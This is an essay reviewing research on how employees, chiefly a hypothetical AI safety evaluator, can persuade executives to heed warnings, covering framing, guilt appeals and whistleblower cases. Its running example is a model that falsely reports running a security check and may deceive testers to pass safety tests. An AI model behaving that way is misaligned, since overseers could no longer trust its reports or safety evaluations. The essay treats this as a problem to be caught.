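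A more serious reason for doubt is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her joint papers came from, attributes the data from all four of these experiments to her, though its organisers have not vetted the answers. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the data, but the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight until an independent team has repeated the experiments. The general pattern has better support from separate research without Gino, in which coworkers tended to rate professionals who felt more powerful as less willing to take advice.

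An executive can be confident of his authority but unsure of his grasp of the technology, so the explanation based on confidence, from the research on power, is compatible with the one based on self-doubt, from Fast and his colleagues. In both accounts, he discounts the warning because the person who brings it threatens his standing. More expertise may not do much to help an evaluator persuade such an executive, but more cooperation might.

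### Interviews with people who build software and AI

Researchers have also interviewed technology workers about what happens when they raise ethical concerns. These interviews are closer to the evaluator's situation, but most interviewees don't work at frontier AI developers. Hardly any are executives, so the interviews show how the problem looks to employees.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns in software work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the respondent's whole industry should exist. Many respondents had identified a problem but couldn't resolve it because of company incentives and "personal precarity", the insecurity of someone who can't afford to lose a job. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to fix what worried them. Widder and colleagues recommend helping practitioners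 build collective power, because training them to spot problems isn't enough.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports on interviews with people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled even though they had official backing, at least on paper. Their companies organised work around product launches and rewarded whatever they could measure, which ethical problems often aren't. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers depended on, so a manager who had agreed to a safeguard might be gone by the next quarter. As a result, individuals took on considerable personal risk when they raised an issue, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Evaluators at frontier developers have an advantage over these workers because they can support their concerns with numerical test results.

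Developers can also set a risk aside before anyone has a warning to send. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use tools and take several steps towards a goal on their own. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. They prioritised risks that threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 of the 35 raised this), its adoption by users (13) or compliance with regulations (11), or that could cause failures after release (12). One developer put off the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it came later on the product roadmap.

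Lee and colleagues conclude that developers who could not tie a risk to business success often met more obstacles than encouragement. Twenty-two developers complained that safeguards added engineering costs, 12 that they made the agent perform less well, and 10 that they competed with business priorities. Fifteen described risks they thought were someone else's responsibility. One, who called himself "the tech guy", considered regulation "not really my concern".

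This suggests that colleagues may take one half of the evaluator's finding more seriously than the other. A model that falsely claims to have run a security check is a broken product, and customers will complain about it. Customers won't be pressing the company to address the possibility that the model deceives testers to pass safety tests. She may easily get the visible fault fixed, but that could be worse than leaving it alone if the fix removes the symptom and not the tendency to deceive.

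Some of the IBM developers, though, gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet knew how to fix it. The group may also have been more attentive than most, since Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on such risks. They all worked for IBM, which sells to businesses and has an internal AI ethics board. A company racing to release the most capable model might put more pressure on its staff, or it might employ more people who joined because they worry about safety.

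### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team (a group studying how to control AI systems more capable than people), says the company penalised him for going to its board. His is the best-known claim of this kind by an employee of a frontier developer, and his account comes mainly from a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

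In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key algorithms. He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says that the board then pressed the leadership about security, that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and that HR gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo. He also says someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

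OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says the official reason was that he had leaked information by sending a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He also says the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disagreed with his description of the company's security, and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. In his account, the incident came after his memo, so either they are talking about two different incidents or one of them has the order wrong.

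Outsiders can't settle this without the warning letter and the dismissal records. Aschenbrenner has an interest in people believing he was punished for being right, and OpenAI has an interest in denying that it punishes employees for raising concerns. But the spokeswoman's statement was about his dismissal and didn't explain the earlier warning from human resources. If he has described that warning accurately, OpenAI penalised him for going over his bosses' heads, even if it later dismissed him for something else, and his colleagues would have learned that they could be penalised for doing the same.

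His account also shows that an employee can get a concern heard and still be harmed for raising it. The memo seems to have had some effect, since the directors asked the leadership about it, but it also harmed its author.

### Staying quiet to keep influence

Aschenbrenner's worry about security was apparently common. In March 2024, a month before his dismissal, Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to TIME, many technical staff privately thought that frontier developers' security couldn't withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker. One employee said their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their employer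 couldn't contain the system it expected to build soon.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of these people were weighing going public against the likelihood that they would lose their ability to influence key decisions later. They kept their concerns private because they thought they could still change something from inside, which is almost the opposite of believing that speaking up is futile.

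Staying silent now to keep influence for later can be a sensible choice. An evaluator who goes to the press this month won't be involved when the company tests its next, more dangerous model. But the same argument will apply each time, because a more important decision always seems to lie ahead, and she may never use the influence she is saving. She may also overestimate how much she has, since executives have good reason to make a worried expert feel consulted.

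Gladstone didn't name the employees or their companies, and TIME didn't report how many of the 200 experts worked at AI developers, so the interviews can't show how widespread this reasoning is. People who agree to talk to a government contractor about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues.

### What the speaker can change and what only the leader can

Employees have some control over how leaders receive their warnings. Whiting and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior*, ran three laboratory experiments that varied, among other things, when an employee spoke up and whether she proposed a solution. Broadly, raters evaluated an employee more favorably when she spoke up early and proposed a solution. The experiments measured what raters thought of the employee, not whether a company acted on her advice, but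 Burris's results suggest that the two often go together.

Raising a concern privately also seems to help. *Keeping it between us* (Isaakyan et al., 2021) found that managers were less willing to endorse an idea when an employee raised it in front of others, because this threatened the managers' image. The rule that Detert and Edmondson's interviewees followed therefore has some truth in it. The evaluator would do well to see the research lead alone before the launch review and bring a specific request, such as two more weeks of testing on a named set of tasks.

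She could also bring allies. A colleague who has reproduced the result can help answer the objection that it is a quirk, and an ally whom the executive already trusts can present it without seeming like a rival. There is less direct evidence for bringing allies than for speaking privately, and bringing more people makes the conversation less private. If five people arrive together with a request, the executive may see a campaign rather than corroboration, so it is probably better to start with one ally.

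Speaking early breaks the rule about solid data, but here she should probably do it anyway. On the first day, she can tell the research lead that she has an odd result, is perhaps 30% confident it matters, and will know more by Friday. That requires much less of him than a finished case for delay just before the launch.

None of this removes the penalty for speaking up. Only leaders can decide who gets promoted, and only they can show employees that a warning sometimes changes a decision, which is the obvious way to counter the sense that speaking up is futile. Leaders can also ask employees for their concerns. In research by Fast and his colleagues, employees spoke up less under managers who didn't ask for input, so an executive who waits for volunteers will miss some warnings. According to Lee and colleagues, efforts to motivate developers work only when leaders signal that reducing risk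 matters as much as commercial goals.

Leaders can also change where they get their information. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Burris found that managers who are central to their unit's communication networks have a good chance of hearing about problems, while those at the edge depend on others to tell them. The head of an AI company with thousands of employees is at the edge of most of its networks. He could meet evaluators every week without their managers and read a sample of the raw transcripts himself.

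## Business arguments, moral arguments and the company's own values

An evaluator who warns an executive about a deceptive model can present it as a commercial liability, a wrong the company is about to commit, or a breach of the company's own promises. Employees in most industries seem to prefer the commercial argument. Research on how managers respond suggests that this is often a mistake, though the advice people draw from this research goes further than the evidence supports.

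### One warning in three forms

Economic framing presents an issue by its effect on profit, cost, reputation or legal exposure. In that form, the evaluator's memo might read:

> The new model told our testers that it had finished a security check it never ran. If a business customer discovers this after the launch, we can expect cancelled contracts, bad press and possibly a lawsuit, which would cost us more than two more weeks of testing.

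Moral framing presents the issue as a matter of right and wrong:

> The new model lies to us about safety checks. The people who will rely on it can't find this out for themselves, and they haven't agreed to take the risk. It would be wrong to release it before we understand why it does this.

Values fit is the link an employee draws between an issue and the company's own stated mission or values:

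> We have told the public that we exist to make sure this technology benefits everyone, and that we don't deploy a high-risk model until we have sufficiently reduced its risks. We can't claim to have sufficiently reduced them based on tests in which the model may have deceived us.

Both business and moral arguments can fit a company's own values. The last memo makes a moral argument that closely fits the company's values, while the one before it would read the same at any company. At a company that prides itself on putting customers first, the evaluator could also tie the economic memo to that value.

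The choice also affects which solutions the executive will accept. Fixing only the visible fault would resolve the concern in the economic memo, but not the concerns in the other two.

### Why employees usually make the business case

In 2001, Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and colleagues published a study of issue selling inside a nonprofit hospital. They collected 82 accounts from 42 midlevel managers of times they had tried, successfully or not, to direct top managers' attention to an issue. According to *Issue Selling in the Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers chose how to present their issues, for example by using the logic of a business plan or connecting the issue to other goals. They also involved peers and superiors, used formal channels, educated themselves before speaking, and thought about when to persist.

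Managers used business-plan logic as one way to argue for issues, even at a nonprofit where those issues included the safety of staff and patients. But Dutton and colleagues recorded what managers at one organisation remembered and believed about their own attempts at persuasion. People can go on believing for a long time that business arguments work best if few of them try anything else.

*Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) showed how far people adjust their reasons for caring about a social issue when they argue for it inside a company. *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) describes the experiment. MBA students each chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about one that avoided it. Each student wrote a memo to persuade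 a boss, peer or subordinate at the company they had read about to care about the issue.

In their memos, the students gave more economic reasons and fewer values-based ones than they had given privately. The shift was larger when they wrote to a boss or to the company that avoided social responsibility. Sonenshein calls this issue crafting, which Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* describes as "embellishing" some aspects of an issue and "subtracting" others. The article gives the example of a human resources manager who wants diverse hiring to redress past discrimination but tells her superiors that it will bring in more customers.

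Sonenshein told Conner that people who adapt to their audience's concerns can bring about change even in unwelcoming companies. That may be true, but his experiment measured what students wrote, not whether a memo persuaded anyone.

The students were most inclined to talk about money when writing to a superior, as an evaluator does when writing to the chief executive. But they talked about it less when the company said it cared. If AI developers resemble the companies that said so, their staff should feel freer than most employees to use moral language.

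Some chief executives themselves choose whether to present an issue in business or moral terms. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016) quotes Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who cancelled company events in Indiana in protest at the state's "Religious Freedom Restoration" Act. Benioff said he had deliberately made a business case and added, "I'm a CEO. I'm not a pastor or politician or a civil-rights leader." By contrast, when religious groups boycotted Starbucks for supporting gay marriage, Howard Schultz said that the company's support was not an economic decision to him. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an executive thinks in purely financial terms, or that an executive who has other motives will admit to them.

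### What a business case leaves out

If the evaluator makes a business case for delaying the launch, the estimated costs may favor launching instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay would cost the company $20 million. She thinks there is a 30% chance the deception is serious, in which case launching now would cost $50 million in lost contracts and legal claims. The expected loss from launching is 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so by her own argument the company should launch.

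If a serious failure would also do $500 million of damage to people who can't sue, the expected harm to everyone is 0.3 × $550 million = $165 million, but the business case still includes only the company's expected loss of $15 million. This gap matters more for the worst AI risks than for most corporate causes, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

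Executives can also accept a business case without acting on it. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology discusses why executives who believe that social responsibility is profitable don't invest more in it. One possible reason is that many other projects are profitable too, and some pay off sooner.

According to Conner, Sonenshein acknowledges two further drawbacks of issue crafting. Employees may feel anxious about saying one thing in public while privately believing another, and the organisation may not recognise the true reasons for what it does. The second could be serious at an AI developer. If the company delays a launch because of a possible scandal, it learns to delay when a scandal is likely. An evaluator who later finds an equally dangerous fault that no customer would notice can't cite that decision as a precedent.

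### What managers responded to

Sonenshein later joined Ashford, David Mayer and Madeline Ong to examine whether employees' habit of talking about money serves them well. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports their three field surveys and one experiment. The researchers defined success as getting a manager to spend time, money, attention and other resources on a social issue, such as protecting the environment or reducing poverty.

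The first survey asked 141 working adults to recall a time they had spoken to management about an important social issue. They rated statements about their argument, such as whether they had "argued it would be a socially good or morally right thing to do" and whether they had argued that the change would fit the organisation's values. The American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) quotes Mayer as saying that almost half of the participants had raised such an issue before, and that they were most successful when they combined the moral argument with the argument about the organisation's values.

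Employees may overrate their own success, so the second survey used 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees described how they had argued, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and whether the organisation had responded. Mayer and colleagues recruited the pairs through a company that works with hundreds of business organisations, including Fortune 500 firms, according to Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause*. Moral language again worked better when it fitted the organisation's mission.

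In the experiment, 170 adults imagined supervising staff at a manufacturing company where an employee had proposed a green technology. They read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. The last survey, of 305 employee–manager pairs, again covered real episodes. The managers reported what resources they had committed and whether they would have felt guilty if they had refused to help.

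| Participants | Who chose the argument | Who judged the result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | The employee | The employee | Moral language worked best with values fit |
| 88 employee–manager pairs | The employee | The manager | Moral language worked best with values fit |
| 170 adults imagining a case | The researchers | The participant | Economic framing beat moral framing |
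| 305 employee–manager pairs | The employee | The manager | Moral language worked best with values fit |

The main survey result is an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Psychologists commonly test for one with an equation like this:

success = a + b₁ × moral language + b₂ × fit + b₃ × (moral language × fit)

Adding one unit of moral language then changes success by b₁ + b₃ × fit. If b₃ is positive, moral language helps more as fit increases. With invented values of b₁ = −0.2 and b₃ = 0.1, an extra unit of moral language lowers success by 0.1 when fit is 1 and raises it by 0.4 when fit is 6. Values fit is therefore a moderator, meaning that it strengthens or weakens the effect of moral language on success.

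Mayer thinks moral language that isn't tied to the company's values might backfire, because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main business. The evaluator's second memo runs this risk, since an executive could agree with all of it and still see the issue as a philosophical question unrelated to the business.

The difference may be modest. Mayer's 2016 slides cover an earlier version of the research with five studies, and the effectiveness averages he plots all fall between 5 and 6, so the best and worst combinations differ by about a point at most. He also reported no effect for the business case. That would mean economic arguments neither helped nor hurt, a much milder conclusion than that employees should avoid them.

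Mayer and colleagues also tested two possible explanations for why moral language works when it is a good fit. One was that it inspires managers, which they measured as prosocial motivation, the wish to benefit other people. The other was that it makes managers feel obligated, which they measured as anticipated guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel later if they fail to act now. Only anticipated guilt explained the effect.

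This result calls for some caution because the managers were recalling past decisions. A manager who has spent money on a cause may conclude that he would have felt guilty if he hadn't. The null result for prosocial motivation is also hard to interpret. If nearly every manager claims a strong wish to help others, the answers vary too little to predict who spent the money.

### Why the experiment favoured the business case

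Mayer and colleagues write in their abstract that all four studies together support their hypothesis. But Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* quotes Mayer as saying that economic framing "yielded better results" than moral framing in the experiment. The two statements probably refer to different comparisons, so both can be true.

Mayer and colleagues hypothesize that moral language is the most influential kind, and that it is especially influential when it fits the company's values. In an invented example, participants rate the employee's persuasiveness at 5.5 for an economic argument, 5.2 for a moral argument that fits the company's values and 4.6 for one that doesn't. These scores would support the claim about fit, because the moral argument scores higher when it fits, and contradict the claim that moral language is the most influential. The experiment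 can therefore count as support for the claim about fit even though the business case won, but not for telling employees that moral arguments generally beat economic ones.

Mayer suggests that the participants, who had no real decision to make, may have answered as they thought managers should, by focusing on profit. This is plausible, because it is easier to be businesslike with an imaginary employee than with a real one who will remember the answer. But real managers presumably also believe that they should focus on profit, and this may influence their real decisions too.

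The experiment is also better evidence than the surveys about what causes persuasion, because the researchers chose the arguments. In the surveys, employees chose them, and an employee who knows that her boss cares about poverty will probably feel free to use moral language with him. He may then fund the project because he already cared about poverty, whatever words she used. The surveys therefore can't establish the cause, although they concern real decisions and the experiment is far from one. Because their results conflict, the evaluator has good reason to keep her business case and add the company's values to it.

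### How far the finding carries to a launch decision

The survey findings are partly protected against the usual complaint about self-reports. A cheerful respondent might rate her moral language, her values fit and her success all highly, which would make the three rise together. But that wouldn't easily explain why moral language helps much more when fit is high than when it is low. In the pairs, the person who described the argument also wasn't the person who judged the result.

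Memory is a bigger problem, because people asked to recall a time they championed a cause may choose one that went well or one they felt strongly about. It is also hard to tell from the surveys whether an employee skilfully linked an issue to the company's mission or the issue was close to it all along. Rice Business points out that managers at a water utility would be easier to recruit for a clean-water campaign than managers at a paper mill. That is surely right, but it doesn't help the evaluator, who can't choose her cause.

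The people and the requests were different too. The managers in these surveys decided whether to support causes such as local charities, disaster relief, or gender and racial equality at work. Presumably few of them were chief executives, who answer to investors and perhaps feel less obliged to any single employee. The first survey's examples also cost a company relatively little, whereas delaying an AI launch holds back the company's main product and may give a rival the lead.

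Perhaps the most important difference is that the two sides may disagree about the facts. A manager who refuses to support disaster relief doesn't usually doubt that there has been a disaster, but an executive who refuses to delay a launch may agree that releasing a dangerous model would be wrong and not believe that this model is dangerous. Moral language can't settle that disagreement, and it may make things worse if he hears it as an accusation that he doesn't care. The evaluator should first find out whether they disagree about the danger or about what the company should do about it. If he says the transcripts are a quirk, she needs more tests. If he says every model has faults and the company has to ship something, she needs an argument about what the company owes people.

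### Arguments from the listener's own values

An executive does not always share the company's values. Psychologists use the term "moral reframing" for arguing a position from the listener's moral values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in six studies of American political issues, including same-sex marriage, universal health care and military spending. Arguments based on the other side's values were typically more persuasive than arguments based on the speaker's own, because they made the position seem consistent with the listener's values.

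People rarely appeal to their audience's values without prompting. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write arguments that would persuade conservatives, and vice versa, offering entry into a $50 prize draw for effective arguments. Fewer than 10% of the arguments matched the intended audience's values, and about a third of the liberals attacked conservative morality.

An evaluator may make the same mistake. If she joined the company because she worries about catastrophe, she will tend to write about catastrophe, but the executive may care more about keeping democratic countries ahead in AI, or about curing diseases. She could tell the first executive that a government can't depend on a model that misreports its own security checks, and the second that hospitals won't trust a model that invents medical results. Both statements are true if her finding is, so she isn't manipulating anyone.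 She could also ask a colleague who shares the executive's outlook to read the memo first, since this colleague will notice sentences that seem obvious only to safety researchers.

These studies measured the opinions of people who lost nothing by changing their minds. A voter can express more support for universal health care in a survey without raising her own taxes, but an executive who accepts the evaluator's argument has to postpone his launch.

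Mayer's slides give some evidence from managers that the more effective argument depends on the audience. In three studies of hiring, he and his colleagues compared business and moral reasons for valuing diversity. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case with women or members of racial minorities. The evaluator should learn about the particular executive rather than guess his values from his demographic group. In the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford and James Detert similarly advise issue sellers to learn what kinds of data their leaders prefer and how they like to receive it.

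Moral arguments can also make compromise harder. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral and economic framings of policies on crime-surveillance software and hiring algorithms, topics closer to AI than those in most of this research. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, the two framings seemed equally persuasive, but moralising an issue could stifle compromise. If an evaluator who wants two more weeks of testing calls the launch unforgivable, it becomes harder for the executive to offer one week and a narrower release, and harder for the evaluator to accept.

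### Selling an issue over months or years

A seller and a buyer usually know each other and will meet again, so several management researchers think it is a mistake to consider only a single memo and meeting, as in the evaluator's example so far. Wickert and de Bakker, in *Pitching for social change*, studied managers responsible for corporate social responsibility who had to win over colleagues with little interest in its moral side. They concluded that building relationships with potential buyers helped these managers overcome resistance.

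*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed employees of a high-tech manufacturer for six years as they tried to introduce environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their tactics changed considerably, partly because they learned from earlier attempts and partly because they gradually accumulated assets. At an AI company, an evaluator's assets might include a record of accurate warnings, or a research lead who owes her a favour. If her last three warnings were accurate, an executive has a reason to take the fourth seriously however she frames it.

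A good relationship doesn't require her to hide her frustration. Lauche and Erez (2023), in *The Relational Dynamics of Issue Selling*, followed middle managers who were trying to bring about strategic change at six manufacturing companies. Earlier researchers had mostly linked discontent with fear that keeps people quiet, but Lauche and Erez found that it can also energise issue selling, particularly when each side tries to see the other's perspective. They describe three patterns, which sellers and listeners create together:

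- productive confrontation;
- avoiding escalation;
- collective moaning.

Safety researchers who complain to one another at lunch about the launch schedule are engaged in collective moaning, which may be good for morale but doesn't inform the executive of their concerns. Avoiding escalation could look more professional but achieve as little, if the evaluator and the research lead have a friendly talk and neither raises whether to delay. In a productive confrontation, the evaluator would tell the research lead plainly that she thinks the launch is a mistake, and he would explain how a delay would hurt his team. They could then look for faster tests that would answer her question.

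This research seems to conflict with the University of Notre Dame's finding that a close relationship with a leader didn't make employees more likely to raise a concern or leaders more receptive. The results may differ because an employee and a leader can be friendly without having a history of raising difficult issues and resolving them. Manufacturing firms also change slowly enough for such a history to develop, whereas frontier AI developers reorganise and replace their models within months. An evaluator with two weeks can't build this kind of relationship in time, so she would have to start well before she needs it. For the present launch, she may have to rely on an ally who already has one.

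### A mission that both sides can cite

Surveys on values fit by Mayer and colleagues suggest that moral language should work unusually well for employees of AI developers, such as an evaluator at OpenAI, who can present a concern as part of the company's mission.

But the executive can cite the mission too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warns against a competitive race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions, but also argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective in addressing the technology's impact on society. An executive can therefore say that a delay would deprive people of a useful model, or that customers will go to a rival with weaker safeguards. These arguments also use moral language that fits the company's values, and the executive may well believe them.

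The managers of the water utility in Rice Business's example would readily join a campaign for clean drinking water because it requires little sacrifice and suits their purpose. The evaluator's request is more like asking them to shut off a city's supply because one sample looked odd. Their mission is both to keep the water clean and to keep supplying it, so managers on each side of the argument could quote it sincerely.

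Mayer and colleagues studied employees who tried to interest a manager in an issue, not disputes in which both sides appealed to the same values. It is therefore uncertain whether appealing to the company's values still helps the evaluator when the executive does so too. The appeal probably at least prevents him from dismissing her concern as none of the company's business, but to win the argument she needs something more specific than the mission.

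A written promise to reduce a named risk before deployment is harder to use as an argument for launching than "benefit all of humanity," which is compatible with almost any launch date. If the employee's finding meets a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, she should quote the exact sentence that sets it. If it doesn't, she can look at what the company is about to tell the public. For example, if the draft safety report states that the model passed its security tests, she can point out that the company doesn't yet know whether that is true. Mission-based reasons to launch on time would not make the statement accurate.

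Quoting a company's values to one of its leaders can sound like an accusation of hypocrisy, and Burris found that managers rate people lower when they seem threatening or disloyal. The evaluator can reduce that risk by writing "we" and by asking for something that would let the company keep its promise.

A reminder of moral standards may have some effect even without an argument. *Moral Symbols* (Desai and Kouchaki, 2017), based on five laboratory studies and one survey within an organisation, found that moral symbols displayed by subordinates discouraged superiors from asking them to do unethical things. An evaluator could try something similar by putting the relevant commitment at the top of every launch document. But the effect may be weaker on an executive who believes the model he wants to release is safe, because he doesn't think he is asking for anything unethical.

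If an employee writes separate memos for the chief executive and the board, only the chief executive's should include the business case. Both memos should state the same facts with the same degree of confidence, because the readers will probably discuss them with each other.

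## Guilt and the wish to do good as reasons to act

In the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, moral language seemed to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused; a wish to help others did not explain the effect. Even so, it would probably be a mistake for an evaluator to try to make an executive feel guilty about a launch. People often get angry when they notice someone trying to make them feel guilty, and an executive who wants to do good may sincerely believe that launching on time is the way to do it.

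### Anticipated guilt and the feelings it resembles

Suppose the executive learns that the new model reported a security check it never ran, and he pictures a hospital discovering the same thing a month after the launch. If he thinks "I'll have wronged the hospital's patients if I let this through", he is anticipating guilt. He would feel the guilt itself after the launch, when he could only make amends.

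Several feelings other than guilt could lead the executive to the same decision. Shame is about what kind of person he is, so he would think he was a reckless man and not just that he had made a reckless decision. Fear of blame depends on other people finding out, so it would go away if he were certain that nobody would ever trace the failure to him, but his guilt would remain. He can also feel empathy without being responsible for the harm, as he might for patients harmed by a rival's model. Prosocial motivation may even lead him to the opposite decision, if he thinks the model will help a thousand hospitals and fail one.

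Surveys can't fully separate guilt from embarrassment. A manager who tells researchers he would have felt guilty may mean he would have been embarrassed in front of the employee who asked.

### The four steps of a guilt appeal

*A Moral Perspective on Guilt Appeals* (Ye, 2022) describes a guilt appeal as pointing out a gap between a person's standards and behaviour and calling for an action that would make up for it. For such an appeal to persuade an executive to delay a launch, the executive has to foresee the harm, accept that he would be responsible for it, see something he can do about it, and expect to regret doing nothing.

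The leader may never picture a victim, because the future victims of an AI failure are not yet identifiable. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* (Erlandsson, Jungstrand and Västfjäll) cites earlier research in which people expected to feel guiltier about failing one identified victim than about failing many statistical ones. The evaluator could describe one particular user, such as a hospital's security manager who trusts the model's report and leaves a server exposed, provided the transcripts make this a realistic case.

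An executive may picture the victim and still not feel responsible. Erlandsson and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios in which the reader had more or less responsibility to help. In one pair, hospitals are short of blood, and giving some would take either half an hour or four hours. Participants consistently expected to feel guiltier about not helping when their responsibility was high. An executive at a large company has many reasons to feel less responsible, and all of them may be true: the Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch, the board could have reversed it, and the customer accepted the terms of use.

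The evaluator may weaken her case if she tells the leader that any harm will be his fault. According to Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, guilt can backfire when a message explicitly holds a person responsible for someone else's suffering. She can make most of the same point by stating a fact, such as that he signs the launch approval on Thursday.

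The executive also needs a remedy. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who feel guilty look for a way to cope, and may avoid or reject the message if they see no way to repair the harm. If the evaluator's memo contains only a warning, the executive can either cancel the launch or ignore the memo. If it requests two weeks of tests on named tasks, he can approve them that afternoon. But the paper also cites experiments in which explicit demands seemed to make people feel coerced, so it may help to let him choose between a delay and a narrower release.

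Finally, an executive may accept all this and still not expect to regret anything, perhaps because he expects to have a good explanation by then. Raineri, Hericher and colleagues, in *A deontic perspective on organizational citizenship behavior toward the environment*, surveyed 503 managers in Mexican organisations about the guilt they would feel if they didn't contribute to their employer's environmental efforts. Guilt played a larger part when a manager's boss gave him the resources and control to act, and when the people around him didn't care about the environment. A survey of a convenience sample can't show what caused the guilt. Still, it seems plausible that an executive's conscience has more effect when the chief executive has given him real authority to delay a launch.

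### Guilt about one's own employees

The best evidence that anticipated guilt changes what business leaders decide comes from research on closing failing businesses. *Managerial Prosocial Preferences and Guilt as an Emotional Barrier to Exit Decisions*, which the journal Management Science accepted, grew out of a 2023 working paper by Daniel Keum and Xin Lucy Liu of Columbia Business School. Its main measure is the exit threshold, the lowest performance a manager will accept before shutting down a line of business, according to IEDP's *Employees Vs Company First*. A manager who closes a division when its return falls below 4% has a higher threshold than one who waits until it falls below 1%.

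The experiments had 1,411 participants, including a sample of senior executives. Participants who cared more about other people set lower thresholds and chose safer investments, which were less likely to force them to close something later. Caring about people led to these choices through anticipated guilt. The guilt and its effect were stronger when employees had no unemployment insurance or public health insurance and so would suffer more from losing their jobs. In a field study of real companies, prosocial managers were also less likely to close or sell businesses as competition from Chinese imports grew.

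So guilt seems to influence large commercial decisions by senior people. But it made managers protect the people they expected to be harmed, their own employees. Shareholders presumably bore much of the cost, and IEDP points out that keeping a failing business open can greatly harm all the employees in the long run.

An AI executive who considers cancelling a model will probably think first of his own staff. He knows the team that spent a year training it, and he may worry that some of them will lose their jobs if the company falls behind. He will never meet most of the people the model could harm. A conscientious executive may therefore resist cancelling a model more than a callous one would.

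The finding about investments is more encouraging for the evaluator. If prosocial managers avoid gambles that could end in layoffs, she can truthfully say that a disastrous launch would hurt the staff as well as the public. She is also asking for only two more weeks of testing, which is much less than a closure. Nobody loses a job over such a short delay, so guilt about employees should give managers little reason to refuse it.

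Knowing the people affected by a decision seems to matter a good deal to executives. Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier studied layoff announcements by American public companies and found that chief executives became more reluctant to lay people off as they formed more connections inside the firm. The pattern was stronger for layoffs near headquarters and during recessions. An AI executive can't get to know the whole public, but could spend a day at a hospital that uses the company's models. It is unclear whether such a visit would change a launch decision.

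Guilt also weakens when somebody else softens the harm. Keum and Meier (2023), in *License to Layoff?*, studied layoffs as American states raised unemployment benefits at different times between 1977 and 2007. Companies that performed worse than their industry laid off 3.9% of their workforce. A 10% rise in benefits increased these layoffs by 25.4%, or about one percentage point. Keum and Meier argue that better benefits lowered the "moral cost" of a layoff, the burden on managers of acting against their own wish not to harm others. Benefits had no effect on capital investment, which raises no such moral concern, so a general change in business conditions is a less likely explanation.

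An AI executive who believes that an outside audit or a monitoring system will catch a model's faults has less reason to expect to feel guilty, and may launch a model they would otherwise have held back. That is fine if the monitoring would catch a model that lies about its security checks, which the evaluator is well placed to test.

The rise in benefits had less effect on layoffs by chief executives under shareholder or financial pressure. Keum and Meier think these executives already had less freedom to act on their moral concerns, and describe the moral cost as fragile and easily suppressed. Executives at a frontier AI developer that has to raise billions of dollars for its next model are also under financial pressure.

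### Telling people how they will feel

None of this research shows that an employee can produce guilt on purpose. Many experiments have tested guilt appeals, mostly in advertising, charity and public health, and their average effect is small. Peng and colleagues pooled the results of 26 studies with 7,512 participants in a meta-analysis. They found an average effect of g = 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who received the guilt appeal would score higher than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average covers seven kinds of outcome, including feeling guilty, so the effect on behaviour alone could be smaller.

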